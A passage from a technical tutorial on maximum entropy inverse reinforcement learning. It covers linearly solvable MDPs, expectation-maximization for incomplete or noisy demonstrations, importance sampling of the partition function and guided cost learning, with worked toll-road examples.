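This repair solves the forward problem but is awkward for the inverse one, because the passive dynamics now contain the unknown reward, and Dvijotham and Todorov's 2010 method requires the passive dynamics to be known in advance. When learning a reward, it is simpler to make each road segment a state, so that a toll on the segment becomes a state cost.

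### Why the causal model is usually outside the class

Write w for exp(V) in the causal model. If action a leads to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), then

w_t(s) = (1/|A|) Σ_a exp(r(s, a)) Π_{s′} w_{t+1}(s′)^{p(s′ | s, a)}.

The product is a weighted geometric mean of the next states' values, so it is not linear in those values, unlike the weighted arithmetic mean in an LMDP. For example, if the lowered and raised bridge have values of 1 and 0.01, their geometric mean at even odds is 0.1, and swapping the values gives 0.1 again. Adding the two cases gives both states a value of 1.01, so their geometric mean is 1.01, whereas a linear formula would give 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

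One could still ask whether some cleverly chosen LMDP predicts the same behaviour. For a single known reward, the answer is yes, trivially. Take the transitions that the causal model predicts, declare them to be the passive dynamics and set every state cost to zero. But learning a reward means comparing many candidate rewards, and no fixed passive dynamics work for all of them. In the causal model, the commuter finds the bridge down as often as up, whatever the rewards are. In an LMDP, the ratio of the two outcomes is

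p(down) z(down) / (p(up) z(up)),

which changes as soon as we change the cost of a raised bridge.

An important exception occurs in continuous time, where a problem can be linearly solvable even though the system is random and its controller can't choose the noise. Dvijotham and Todorov's 2010 paper covers this case, in which control and noise act in the same directions and the penalty on a control u is ‖u‖²/(2σ²), where σ² measures the strength of the noise.

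Suppose a helicopter is a distance d from its target, gusts over the next time step of length h add a variance of h to its position, and the future cost of ending up at x is x²/2. The LMDP agent moves the expected position to d/(1 + h) and also reduces the variance from h to h/(1 + h). A real pilot, who can push the helicopter but can't calm the wind, chooses the same expected position but can't reduce the variance. This difference shrinks as the steps get shorter. The LMDP agent removes half the variance when h = 1, 9% when h = 0.1 and 1% when h = 0.01. Dvijotham and Todorov state in their 2012 chapter that in the limit of short steps, the agent's extra freedom doesn't change the optimal control.

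The exception depends on the odd assumption that the control cost of a given push falls as the wind gets stronger. Dvijotham and Todorov reply that rescaling the state cost can compensate for this, which works as long as the wind stays the same. But a helicopter doesn't use less fuel in stronger wind, so a state cost fitted in light wind would need rescaling before we used it in strong wind.

### Uniform passive dynamics and the number of exits

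Dvijotham and Todorov compare two formulas for the probability of a path. In the maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning method that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, the probability is proportional to exp(−Σ q). In an LMDP, it is p(τ) exp(−Σ q)/z(start). Dvijotham and Todorov conclude that the two are identical when the passive dynamics are uniform. Ziebart and colleagues had started from a problem of estimating probabilities, and until this result it wasn't clear which control problem, if any, their drivers were solving.

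But uniform passive dynamics don't make every path equally probable. If state s has k(s) exits, a path's passive probability is the product of 1/k(s) over the states it passes through. This product cancels only if it is the same for every path. Suppose a driver can take one of two routes, each with one junction in the middle. The first junction has two exits and the second has four. All six paths have the same length and no costs.

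| Model | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every path | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| LMDP, uniform passive dynamics | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The same LMDP with state cost −log k(s) | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If all six paths have equal weight, the driver takes the second route with probability 2/3, because it contains four of them. In the LMDP with no costs, both junctions have a desirability of 1, so the driver follows the passive dynamics. A state cost of −log k(s) raises the desirabilities to 2 and 4, which restores the one-to-two ratio between the routes. These costs are negative, but we can add log 4 to each state's cost without changing the path probabilities, because all paths have the same length. The first junction then has a cost of 0.69 and the second has a cost of 0.

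Dvijotham and Todorov's own 2012 chapter contains the correction. Their formula for the state cost is minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which equals −log k(s) when all action costs are zero. This is the same adjustment that reconciled the labelled model with the three equally good paths. When transitions are deterministic and rewards depend only on states, the 2010 claim is exactly right for the labelled model, in which a random driver chooses evenly at each junction. It is wrong for the kind of model Ziebart and colleagues wanted, which gives equal weight to equally good paths.

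How much this matters depends on how flexible the costs are. If each state's cost can be fitted separately, the costs can compensate for log k(s). The two methods then fit the same behaviour and find the same desirabilities, and only the state costs differ. If the costs depend on a few features, such as road type and speed, they may be unable to reproduce log k(s), in which case the fitted behaviour differs too.

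Both models can fit the same data perfectly and still predict different behavior when the roads change. Suppose two thirds of drivers take the second route. The path model fits this with equal costs, while the LMDP with uniform passive dynamics fits it only if the first junction costs 0.69 more. If the city then closes two of the second junction's four exits, the path model predicts an even split, while the LMDP still predicts that two thirds will take the second route. Only data from such a change could show which model describes drivers better.

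The correction can also fail when trips have no fixed length. To match a path model with cost q(s), an LMDP needs a state cost of q(s) − log k(s), which is negative if q(s) is below log k(s). At a junction with three exits, this threshold is about 1.10 per step. Adding a constant to every state's cost could remove the negative values, but it would also penalise long trips. If q(s) is below the threshold, the number of paths can grow faster than their weights shrink. The sum over all paths is then infinite, and the path model has no probabilities to match.

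All of this assumes deterministic transitions. If transitions are random, the passive dynamics have to include the environment's transition probabilities, which are rarely uniform. Even without randomness, Dvijotham and Todorov regard uniform passive dynamics as a serious restriction for physical systems, because a leg or a pendulum has a natural motion that a good controller exploits.

### Fitting an LMDP to an ordinary agent

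Most demonstrators have ordinary actions with uncertain results, so Dvijotham and Todorov also ask how well an LMDP can approximate them. They look for a state cost and passive dynamics that give every real action its original cost ℓ(s, a):

q(s) + KL(p(· | s, a) ‖ p(· | s)) = ℓ(s, a) for every action a.

For the inverse problem, they assume that ℓ is an unknown cost of the state plus a known cost of the action. The construction needs as many actions as there are possible next states, so it doesn't work for the drawbridge, which has two actions and three outcomes. Even where it works, the LMDP agent can choose distributions that no real action produces, so it may not behave like an agent limited to the real actions.

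Their test was a grid world with obstacles, where the cost depended only on the cell. The agent had one action for each neighbouring cell, including diagonals. An action succeeded with probability 0.9 and otherwise led to one of the other neighbours at random. By symmetry, the passive dynamics are uniform over the neighbours. In an open cell with eight neighbours, each real action has a divergence of 1.56 from the passive dynamics, so q(s) is 1.56 lower than the true cost. In a corner with three neighbours, the difference is 0.70. In an open cell, the LMDP agent could move to its chosen neighbour with certainty at an extra cost of 0.52, but no action lets the real agent do this.

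Their fastest algorithm fits the cost-to-go v instead of the state cost, because the negative log-likelihood of the observed transitions is a convex function of v that is easy to compute. The linear equation then gives q directly, without solving a control problem in every round of fitting. (*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) objects that a value function may not carry over to different dynamics as a reward does, but this applies to v more than to the q computed from it.)

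Dvijotham and Todorov gave every algorithm the true frequencies of an optimal agent in the ordinary decision problem, rather than sampled demonstrations. Their algorithm was faster than three earlier ones on every grid size, and about 20 times faster than fitting the state costs directly, which they treat as equivalent to the maximum entropy method. Their algorithm's policy cost 6% more than the optimal one on the size-9 grid and 0.3% more on the size-40 grid. Two of the earlier algorithms, by Abbeel and Ng and by Syed and colleagues, recovered the optimal policy exactly, but they don't produce a cost function.

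This is good evidence that the approximation can work for an agent that doesn't control chance, although the test was fairly easy. The data were unlimited, and the discount factor of 0.5 meant that a cost five steps away counted for only 3% of its size. The slips were also symmetrical, so no action was a gamble like the drawbridge. Todorov reports similar results for the forward problem. The R² between the LMDP's cost-to-go and the original problem's was 0.986 in a grid world and 0.993 in a machine-repair problem. In the machine-repair problem, the LMDP's policy did 1% worse than the optimal policy, while a random policy did 64% worse.

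A good policy is weaker evidence of how strongly the demonstrator prefers one state to another. In an open cell, an optimal agent reaches its intended neighbour 63 times as often as any other particular neighbour, because its action succeeds 90% of the time. Taken alone, this ratio implies a difference of log 63, or 4.14, in the LMDP's cost-to-go. The frequencies would be the same if the true difference were 0.01, because an optimal agent always picks the better neighbour, however small its advantage. Fitting all the cells together limits this error, and the recovered cost-to-go looked very similar to the true one, but it still partly reflects how often actions fail.

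Dvijotham and Todorov's most striking result is on an inverted pendulum, where their algorithm's policy had an average cost of 13.06, compared with 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's and 57.21 for Syed and colleagues'. But the pendulum problem was linearly solvable, so their model was correct by construction. The other two algorithms could also use only a limited set of actions, and Abbeel and Ng's had only 10.

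## When does the fit need expectation-maximization?

Every fit so far has used complete demonstrations, with every state and action known. Real records have gaps. A car enters a tunnel, someone steps in front of the camera, or the log shows a driver's route but not the purpose of the trip. Expectation-maximization (EM) is a standard way to fit a probability model to such records. It alternates between an *E-step*, which uses the current parameters to calculate the probabilities of the missing quantities, and an *M-step*, which refits the parameters as if those probabilities were data.

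### Complete demonstrations don't need it

Complete demonstrations don't require EM, even though Z is a marginal likelihood with the trajectory as its hidden variable. Z averages over trips that a random driver might have taken, not over missing parts of the record. In the objective R(τ) − log Z(φ), the first term has no hidden variables, and the gradient of log Z(φ) is an average that we can compute with forward and backward messages.

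EM would also bound log Z in the wrong direction. It works by raising a lower bound on the objective, but log Z has a minus sign here, so a lower bound on log Z gives an upper bound on the objective. For the driver whose ten recorded trips averaged 0.4 tolls, the model's average at θ = 0 is one toll, which gives the bound log Z(θ) ≥ −θ. The objective is therefore at most −0.4θ + θ = 0.6θ. Maximising this bound would send θ to infinity, although the best value is 1.06.

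Bogert (2022), in *Notes on Generalizing the Maximum Entropy Principle to Uncertain Data*, reaches the same conclusion starting from the maximum entropy principle. If every observation determines the whole trajectory, the demonstrator's average features don't depend on the parameters, so we can follow the gradient without expectation-maximization.

EM suits the forward problem, where log Z has a plus sign. Dayan and Hinton in 1997, and Toussaint and Storkey in 2006, used it to find a policy for a known reward. For example, suppose θ is fixed at 1.06 and the driver starts by choosing among the three routes at random. The E-step finds that 68% of the trips labeled optimal use the free route, and the M-step makes the route shares among those trips the new policy. The next round raises the free route's share to 88%, and further rounds bring it close to 100%. EM makes the driver better at avoiding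 tolls but doesn't estimate θ, which we fixed in advance.

### Filling in a missing toll

Suppose we learn of five more trips by the same driver, but know only that each used a toll route. Write y for the part of a trip that we observe. Its log-likelihood is

log p(y | O = 1, φ) = log Z_y(φ) − log Z(φ),

where Z_y(φ) is the sum of p0(τ) exp(R(τ)) over the trajectories that agree with y. It is the probability that a random trajectory matches the record and earns all its labels. For a complete trajectory, the sum has one term and we recover the old objective. For each of the five new trips it has two, (exp(−θ) + exp(−2θ))/3. This marginal likelihood has a plus sign, so EM applies.

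At θ = 1.06, a toll trip has two tolls with probability 25.7%, so the E-step counts each new trip as 1.257 tolls. The average over all 15 trips is (4 + 5 × 1.257)/15 = 0.686. The M-step sets θ to 0.49, which makes the model's average 0.686 too. This lower θ means the driver minds tolls less and is more likely to have paid two on a toll trip, so the E-step needs repeating.

| θ | Chance that a new trip had two tolls | Average tolls, all 15 trips | Log-likelihood |
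|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 | 25.7% | 0.686 | −13.795 |
| 0.49 | 38.0% | 0.727 | −12.327 |
| 0.42 | 39.6% | 0.732 | −12.304 |
| 0.41 | 39.8% | 0.733 | −12.303 |

Each round of EM removes about 87% of the remaining error. The 13% that remains equals the share of the information about θ that we lose by not knowing the exact number of tolls on the five trips. EM converges more slowly as this share grows.

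Simpler methods give different estimates. Dropping the five trips leaves θ at 1.06, which overstates the driver's dislike of tolls because all five included tolls. Assuming that the driver took the most probable route on each of the five trips, the one with a single toll, gives 0.64.

The estimate of 0.41 assumes that the five trips would have been recorded whichever route the driver took. If they come from a camera on the toll roads, only toll trips could have been recorded, whatever the value of θ. The five trips then add no information about θ, and the estimate should stay at 1.06. EM can fill in missing values, but it can't determine why they are missing.

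The likelihood in the table rises every round, and this is true of EM in general. Let q be any distribution over the trajectories that agree with y. Then

log Z_y(φ) ≥ E_q[ R_φ(τ) + log p0(τ) − log q(τ) ],

with equality when q is the model's own distribution given y. The E-step chooses this q, so the bound touches the log-likelihood at the current parameters. The M-step then maximises E_q[R_φ(τ)] − log Z(φ), which raises the log-likelihood by at least as much as it raises the bound.

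The M-step maximizes the original objective, with filled-in averages in place of recorded ones, so for linear rewards each M-step is a complete maximum entropy problem. In many uses of EM, the M-step is a simple formula, such as a weighted mean. In the toll example, it is a quadratic equation in exp(−θ). On a road network, there is no such formula because the model's averages depend on φ through every backward message. The M-step then needs its own gradient ascent.

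The M-step doesn't have to run to convergence, since any increase in its objective also increases the likelihood. If it takes one gradient step, EM is the same as gradient ascent on the log-likelihood. For linear rewards, both gradients equal the average features given the record minus the average features without it. So an incomplete record never strictly requires EM. The advantage of EM is that it can reuse an existing program that fits complete demonstrations.

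### Why EM can stop at the wrong reward

When the reward is linear and the demonstrations are complete, the objective is concave, so every local maximum is global. If the demonstrations have gaps, the objective contains log Z_y − log Z, a difference between two convex functions, and can have several local maxima.

Suppose we have ten trips by another driver. One was free, one had two tolls, and for the other eight we know only that the driver didn't take the one-toll route. EM can stop at three values of θ.

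| θ | Hidden trips with two tolls | Log-likelihood | Entropy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.32 | 93% | −5.00 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 50% | −5.44 | 1.10 |
| 1.32 | 7% | −5.00 | 0.70 |

The driver may dislike tolls and have taken the free route on most of the eight trips, or may like tolls and have paid two on most of them. Both explanations fit the record equally well. The value θ = 0 fits worse than any other value nearby, but expectation-maximization stays there if it starts there. The E-step splits the hidden trips evenly, which makes the average one toll, and the M-step then returns θ = 0.

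The usual remedy is to run EM from several random starting points and keep one of the solutions. Bogert (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, keeps the solution with the highest entropy. This follows the principle of *latent maximum entropy*, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2001. The principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those whose average features match the filled-in averages, which depend on the distribution too.

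In the example, θ = 0 satisfies this condition and has the highest possible entropy, so choosing the solution with the highest entropy gives the worst of the three fits. Bogert proves that the most likely reward also maximises entropy, but only if we hold the filled-in averages at their final values, and all three rows of the table maximise entropy under that restriction. In the labelled model, likelihood is the more natural way to choose between solutions.

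The starting point also matters. According to *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2023), *The Principle of Latent Maximum Entropy*, as Wang and colleagues' algorithm solves it, is a special case of a more general principle. The proof starts the search from a uniform distribution. In the example, that is θ = 0, so starting slightly to one side would be safer.

### States and actions out of sight

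Robots that learn by watching often lose sight of the demonstrator. Deleting the hidden states from the model can remove features that explain the behaviour, such as a goal behind a tree. Bogert's dissertation describes HiddenDataEM, which Bogert developed with Lin, Doshi and Kulić. Its E-step averages the features over all possible ways of completing each trajectory, and its M-step is ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

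The number of completions grows exponentially with the length of the gap. With five hidden states and four actions, a gap of three steps has 8,000 completions and a gap of six has 64 million. For long gaps, Bogert uses Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one missing state or action given its neighbours. The likelihood can then fall by chance from one round to the next, so Bogert fixes the number of rounds in advance.

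We can compute the same averages for an exact E-step without listing the completions, using forward and backward messages that give zero weight to any state inconsistent with the record.

Bogert first tested the method in a simulation where a drone watches a fugitive run through a grid for a safe cell, with two candidate cells. Foliage can hide parts of the grid, and each move succeeds 90% of the time. The drone recorded up to 50 trajectories of five steps. Bogert compared HiddenDataEM with a method that deletes hidden states and another that matches average features over the visible states only.

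With the whole grid in view, HiddenDataEM gave the same results as the ordinary maximum entropy method, as expected. When foliage hid the column containing both candidate cells, deleting the hidden states failed badly, while HiddenDataEM and the visible-only method did about equally well. But the visible-only method requires the same states to be hidden in every trajectory. HiddenDataEM also worked when the drone moved and the hidden area changed, and its errors fell with more trajectories.

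In a second experiment, a robot arm learned from a person's demonstrations to sort 24 balls of four types. Half were soft clay, representing ripe fruit, and half were ping-pong balls. Cameras and motion capture recorded where the hand moved, but not how hard it gripped. The only clue to grip force was that gentle grips took slightly longer on average, though the durations overlapped a lot. In Bogert's model, the robot drops a ball 10% of the time with a gentle grip and 1% with a hard one, so it grips gently only if the learned reward favours doing so.

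| Method | Sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete states with hidden actions | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Match visible states only | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| HiddenDataEM | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy with the true grips | 23 | 1 | 0 |

All four methods learned which bin each ball belonged in. They differed in what they inferred about the grip, and HiddenDataEM did as well as the method that was given the true grips. With only 24 balls, the difference between one and three dropped balls means little, but the difference between 11 damaged balls and none is large enough to be good evidence that EM can infer a hidden action from an indirect clue.

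Bogert derives the method by maximising entropy. Because the filled-in averages depend on the unknown distribution, the exact solution doesn't have the form exp(R(τ))/Z, so Bogert follows Wang and colleagues in dropping the terms that prevent it from having this form. The labelled graphical model has the advantage of not needing this approximation, because the exponential comes from the definition of the labels, and EM then works on the exact likelihood.

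Bogert's formula for a trajectory's probability leaves out the transition probabilities, though both experiments have random transitions. A later version uses the causal model, where the likelihood is certain to rise if the M-step fits the log-probabilities of the filled-in actions. Matching average features is only approximately equivalent to this fit when the record is short, as with the commuter who was lucky at the drawbridge.

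### Noisy observations

HiddenDataEM assumes that whatever the robot sees, it sees perfectly. Bogert, Gui and Doshi (2022), in *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, remove this assumption. They require a known probability p(ω | τ) for each observation ω given the true trajectory, and their E-step uses Bayes' rule:

p(τ | ω, φ) ∝ p(ω | τ) · p(τ | O = 1, φ).

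The M-step stays the same. If each observation reveals part of the trajectory exactly and nothing about the rest, the method reduces to HiddenDataEM.

Bogert and colleagues show that with unlimited data, the true distribution satisfies their matching conditions. It generally doesn't if we replace each observation with the trajectory that most probably caused it. In randomly generated problems, their method kept improving with more data, while the method using the most probable trajectories levelled off at a larger error. But distributions other than the true one may also satisfy the conditions. If a sensor gives the same readings whatever the driver does, every distribution satisfies them, so we can't learn the reward from any amount of data.

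Their test simulated another fugitive, this time moving among 11 states with a tracking device that sends signals to a radio tower. The signal becomes less accurate with distance, and a mountain range often blocks it. The new method had low lost value, the measure that Snoswell and colleagues used, at both noise levels. With low noise, HiddenDataEM improved at first and then stopped at a fairly high error. It treated each signal as accurate and missing signals as gaps in the data, although a missing signal suggests that the fugitive is behind the mountains.

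The method requires p(ω | τ), which is often hard to obtain. A trained image classifier can estimate it, but the classifier's output also reflects how common each category was in its training data. Bogert's notes show how to replace those frequencies with the current model's. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of pictures of the one-toll and two-toll roads gives a 70% chance that a car is on the two-toll road. At θ = 0.41, the one-toll road is about 1.5 times as common as the two-toll road, so the corrected chance is 61%.

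*Inverse reinforcement learning under noisy observation* (Shahryari, 2016) uses EM when both states and actions are hidden, for example when a robot can only hear the demonstrator move. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) also treats the source of each observation as hidden, because a robot may confuse the demonstrator with something in the background. In the paper's simulation, a robot watches another robot sort good onions from blemished ones while people walk past, one in a shirt the same colour as the robot's gripper.

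With rough guesses about the source of each observation, Bogert and Doshi's method achieved very low error with four or more trajectories. Learning from the true trajectories needed two to do so. Choosing the most likely state and action at each step didn't improve with more trajectories. Treating every source as equally likely didn't improve either, so the method still needs some information about where its observations come from.

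### Which goal the demonstrator had

Even a complete trajectory may leave its purpose unclear. A driver may want a cheap trip one day and a quick one the next. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) assumes that each trajectory follows one of K possible intentions, each with its own reward. The hidden variable is the intention behind each trajectory.

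If ρ_j is the share of trajectories with intention j, the E-step gives trajectory i a probability of

z_ij ∝ ρ_j · p(τ_i | φ_j).

The M-step sets each ρ_j to the average of z_ij over trajectories, then fits each reward φ_j to all the trajectories, weighted by z_ij. Suppose the driver has θ = 1.06 on 70% of mornings. On the other 30%, the driver is in a hurry and has θ = −1.06, because the toll roads are faster. A trip with two tolls then has a 78% chance of being hurried, compared with 5% for a free trip.

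With maximum entropy models, the M-step separates into K concave problems, one for each reward. EM never lowers the likelihood, but the likelihood can have many maxima. For example, swapping the names of two intentions gives another equally good solution.

Short trips may not contain enough information to separate the intentions. The original ten trips had shares of 70%, 20% and 10% for zero, one and two tolls. A driver who refuses all tolls on 30% of mornings and has θ = 0.69 on the rest would produce these shares. A driver who pays two tolls on 4% of mornings and has θ = 1.25 on the rest would produce the same ones. Longer trajectories help because each one records many choices made under the same intention.

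Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with puddles. Five of the 12 trajectories came from an expert who avoided the puddles on the way to the goal, and seven came from one who ignored them. The algorithm could use up to five clusters, but it found two distinct policies, and the other three clusters were copies. It assigned the clear cases correctly and divided the ambiguous ones between clusters. After one round, it gave one ambiguous trajectory a 30% chance of coming from the expert who avoided puddles.

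In a driving simulator, a person then imitated four kinds of driver, including a "student" who avoids collisions but doesn't mind leaving the road. The algorithm had to identify a new driver's intention from a short sample. It averaged the learned rewards, weighted by the probability of each intention, and found the best policy for that average. That policy maximises expected reward, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. This method did better than learning from the new driver alone, and better than treating all the demonstrations as having a single intention.

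Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also tried seven learning algorithms in the M-step and found that maximum entropy and their own turn-by-turn method were the most effective. Both maximise a likelihood, as the M-step requires. EM loses its guarantee if the algorithm optimises a different objective.

Someone still has to choose K, the number of rewards. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) infers this number from the data, using a prior distribution and random sampling instead of EM. Bogert's dissertation also describes work by Nguyen and colleagues, who use EM for demonstrators whose intention changes during a trajectory.

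### Whether a step was optimal at all

All these methods assume that every label in a demonstration equals 1. If we drop this assumption and treat the labels as unknown, we can't fit the reward. The probabilities of O_t = 1 and O_t = 0 add up to one for any reward, so summing over both values leaves only the reference distribution p0(τ), which doesn't depend on the reward. We need to assume instead that the labels equal 1 in most demonstrations.

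A simple version assumes that a share ε of trips are random, while the rest come from drivers who earned every label:

p(τ) = (1 − ε) · p(τ | O = 1, φ) + ε · p0(τ).

The E-step calculates the probability that each trip is of the second kind, and the M-step uses these probabilities as weights. This is the two-intention model with one reward fixed at zero. As in the general case, the likelihood never falls from one iteration to the next, but it can have several peaks.

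For the original ten trips, with ε = 0.1 and θ = 1.06, a free trip has a 95% chance of being a genuine demonstration, and the trip with two tolls has a 69% chance. Giving the two-toll trip less weight raises θ to 1.21 in the first round, and θ converges near 1.26. The model now treats some of the driver's willingness to pay tolls as noise. But a reward with a separate value for each route fits the same ten trips exactly, with no noise, so an unusual trip may be a mistake or may mean that our reward function is too simple.

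*Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) replaces the yes-or-no label with a hidden reliability α between 0 and 1 for each action. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(αQ(s, a)), where Q is its value under the optimal policy. At α = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and at α = 1 the reward has its full effect. The paper sets α = exp(−γ²) and gives γ a Laplace distribution. The distribution's sharp peak at zero makes most actions almost fully reliable, while its long tails allow a few to be very unreliable.

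This E-step has no exact formula, so Zheng and colleagues approximate it with a variational method and random samples. Their M-step draws rewards from a random walk and takes the mean. Neither step is exact, so EM's usual guarantee that the likelihood never falls doesn't apply.

In simulated grid worlds where 10% of the trajectories were unreliable, the method recovered the reward more accurately than a model that assumed every action was reliable, and it was better at detecting the unreliable trajectories. It also did better than a version with a Gaussian prior, whose lighter tails make it harder to dismiss an extreme action.

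They then used more than 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen, on a network of about 500 road segments. About 10% of the training trips were by taxis that were empty or making an obvious detour. On separate trips with passengers, the method typically gave each of the driver's actual choices a probability of about 96%, clearly better than the other two models. But the driver of an empty taxi isn't necessarily an unreliable demonstrator, because he or she is looking for a passenger. The reliability model can only give such trips less weight, whereas a model with two intentions could learn what these drivers want.

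## How is the reward fitted when the marginal likelihood cannot be computed?

Exact fitting and EM both need Z, which we have so far computed with forward and backward messages. These work only if we can list the states and know the transition probabilities. Neither condition holds for a robot arm that puts plates into a dish rack. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) described such an arm by 32 numbers: seven joint angles, the positions of three points on the gripper, and the rates at which all of these change. Even with only ten possible values per number, there would be 10³² states, and the exact algorithm of Snoswell and colleagues takes time proportional to the square of the number of states. The transition probabilities for a plate that scrapes against a rack are also unknown. But we can run the robot and record what happens, and sampling methods estimate Z from such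 records.

### Estimating Z from sampled trips

Z is the average of exp(R(τ)) over random behaviour, so the simplest way to estimate it is to act at random many times and average exp(R(τ)) over the results. For the driver with three routes and θ = 1.06, 58 random trips give Z with a standard error of 10%. For a trip with 20 such choices in a row, the same precision requires about 970,000 trips, because most of Z then comes from a small share of high-reward trajectories that random behaviour rarely produces.

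*Importance sampling* uses a policy π that produces good trajectories more often, and corrects for the fact that it does. If q(τ) is the probability of a trajectory under π, then

Z(φ) = Σ_τ p0(τ) exp(R(τ)) = Σ_τ q(τ) w(τ) = E_q[w(τ)], where w(τ) = p0(τ) exp(R(τ)) / q(τ).

The probabilities of the starting state and of every transition appear in both p0 and q, so they cancel:

p0(τ) / q(τ) = Π_t 1 / (|A| π(a_t | s_t)).

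With M sampled trajectories, the estimate is therefore

Ẑ = (1/M) Σ_j exp(R(τ_j)) / Π_t |A| π(a_t | s_t).

The weight depends only on the candidate reward, the recorded states and actions, and the policy's probabilities. Its average under the policy is exactly Z, even with random transitions, if the policy has some chance of taking every action. For example, a commuter drives to the drawbridge one time in six. A trip on the ring road has a weight of 0.3, a trip over a lowered bridge 3, and a trip to a raised bridge 0.03. The average of these weights under the commuter's policy is 0.5025, which is the Z of the exact posterior model. Sampling can therefore estimate Z without knowledge of the dynamics, but the model's optimism remains because it is part of Z.

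The gradient of log Z has a similar estimate, a weighted average over the samples:

∇ log Z ≈ Σ_j w(τ_j) ∇R(τ_j) / Σ_j w(τ_j).

This is a ratio of two estimates, so it has a bias, which shrinks as M grows.

### The ideal sampler is the posterior

The ideal sampler is the exact posterior, q(τ) = p0(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z. It gives every trajectory a weight of exactly Z, so one sample is enough to determine Z. In the toll example, every trip has a weight of 0.489.

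We need Z to write down the posterior, but we can train a policy to approach it without Z by maximising expected reward plus entropy, as in the causal model. The policy can match the posterior if transitions are deterministic, but usually can't if they are random.

In a random environment, this training can make the sampler worse. The best policy in the causal model takes the bridge one time in six, and its importance weights have a standard deviation of 0.76. Choosing each route with equal probability reduces this to 0.35, because just over half of Z comes from the bridge.

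### A route the sampler never takes

Suppose the sampler draws the free route and the one-toll route equally often and never draws the two-toll route. At θ = 1.06, its estimate of the marginal likelihood converges to (1 + 0.346)/3 = 0.449 instead of 0.489. If θ is the only parameter, its fitted value falls from 1.06 to 0.41.

The error is worse if each route has its own reward. One of the ten demonstrations had two tolls, so raising the reward of that route raises the average reward of the demonstrations. It should also raise Z, but the estimate of Z includes no two-toll trip and stays the same. The reward of the two-toll route therefore keeps rising, to its maximum of zero in the labelled model and without limit in an ordinary neural network.

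Small batches cause a similar failure even if the sampler covers every route. With random sampling and one trip per batch, log Ẑ is the reward of that trip, which averages −θ. The objective is then −0.4θ + θ = 0.6θ, the same misleading bound we got by applying EM to complete demonstrations. Maximizing it sends θ to infinity. Batches of two trips do the same, but batches of three or more don't.

Finn and colleagues ran into this problem with small batches, which often made their objective unbounded. To prevent this, they added the demonstrations in each batch to the samples used to estimate log Z. The estimate then can't fall far below the reward of the best demonstration in the batch, so the objective has an upper limit.

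### Guided cost learning

Earlier methods drew their samples from a fixed distribution, either uniform or close to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning improves the sampler and the reward together. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and add the new trajectories to all the earlier ones.
2. Estimate the gradient from random batches of demonstrations and samples, and update the reward.
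3. Fit a simple linear model of the dynamics around the newest trajectories.
4. Use this model to improve the policy's expected reward plus entropy, with a limit on how far the policy can move.

The samples come from many successive policies, so each trajectory's weight uses its average probability under all of them. The demonstrations need a probability too, but the demonstrator's policy is unknown. Finn and colleagues approximate this probability with the density of a Gaussian fitted to the demonstrated trajectories.

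They tested the procedure on a simulated point mass, where they knew the true distribution of trajectories. The divergence between the learned and true distributions, summed over 100 time steps, was 231 with the true probabilities of the demonstrations and 273 with the Gaussian estimate. The Gaussian estimate therefore adds little error, but even with the true probabilities the divergence is 2.3 per step, which is larger than their description, "very close", suggests. Without the weights, the learned trajectories had about the right mean but far too much variance, and without the entropy term they had no variance.

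The main experiments used a real PR2 robot. In one task it had to place a plate gently in a slot of a dish rack, and in the other it had to pour almonds from one cup into another, using camera images to find the target. The experiments compared the method with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed sampler. Both methods used neural network rewards.

| Method | Plate placed | Almonds poured into cup |
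|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy method | 0% | 10% |
| Guided cost learning, policy trained with the reward | 100% | 84.7% |
| Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward | 100% | 34% |

The first two rows are strong evidence for adapting the sampler. The last row is a reason for caution about the reward, because a policy trained together with it succeeded at pouring, but a new policy trained on the finished reward usually failed. According to Finn and colleagues, the reward learned for a complex task explains the demonstrations only locally. They suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward, which is reasonable for teaching a robot but defeats the purpose of inferring preferences.

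The objective also includes two penalties. The first penalizes abrupt changes in the reward along a trajectory, and the second favors a reward that rises steadily during a demonstration. Without the first, the simulated robot failed to insert a peg into a hole. The penalties suit tasks with a single goal, but with them the result is no longer a pure maximum likelihood estimate.

Gleave and Toyer point out that the policy doesn't have to be optimal at each reward update, because the importance weights correct for the difference. An imperfect sampler that covers all the important trajectories makes the gradient noisier and, in small batches, somewhat biased. If the sampler misses some important trajectories, the error can be of any size.

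### A classifier that knows the policy's probabilities

A *generative adversarial network* consists of two models that train against each other. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. If p is the distribution of real data and q is the generator's, and both are equally common, the best possible discriminator is

D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)).

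Normally the discriminator has to learn this whole function, because q is unknown. In reinforcement learning the generator is a policy, and we know its probabilities. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* therefore fills in q and learns only p, for which it uses the maximum entropy model. In the notation used here,

D(τ) = (p0(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z) / (p0(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z + q(τ)).

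The transition probabilities cancel again, and the log-odds that a trajectory is a demonstration are

log [ D(τ) / (1 − D(τ)) ] = R(τ) − Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t) − T log |A| − log Z.

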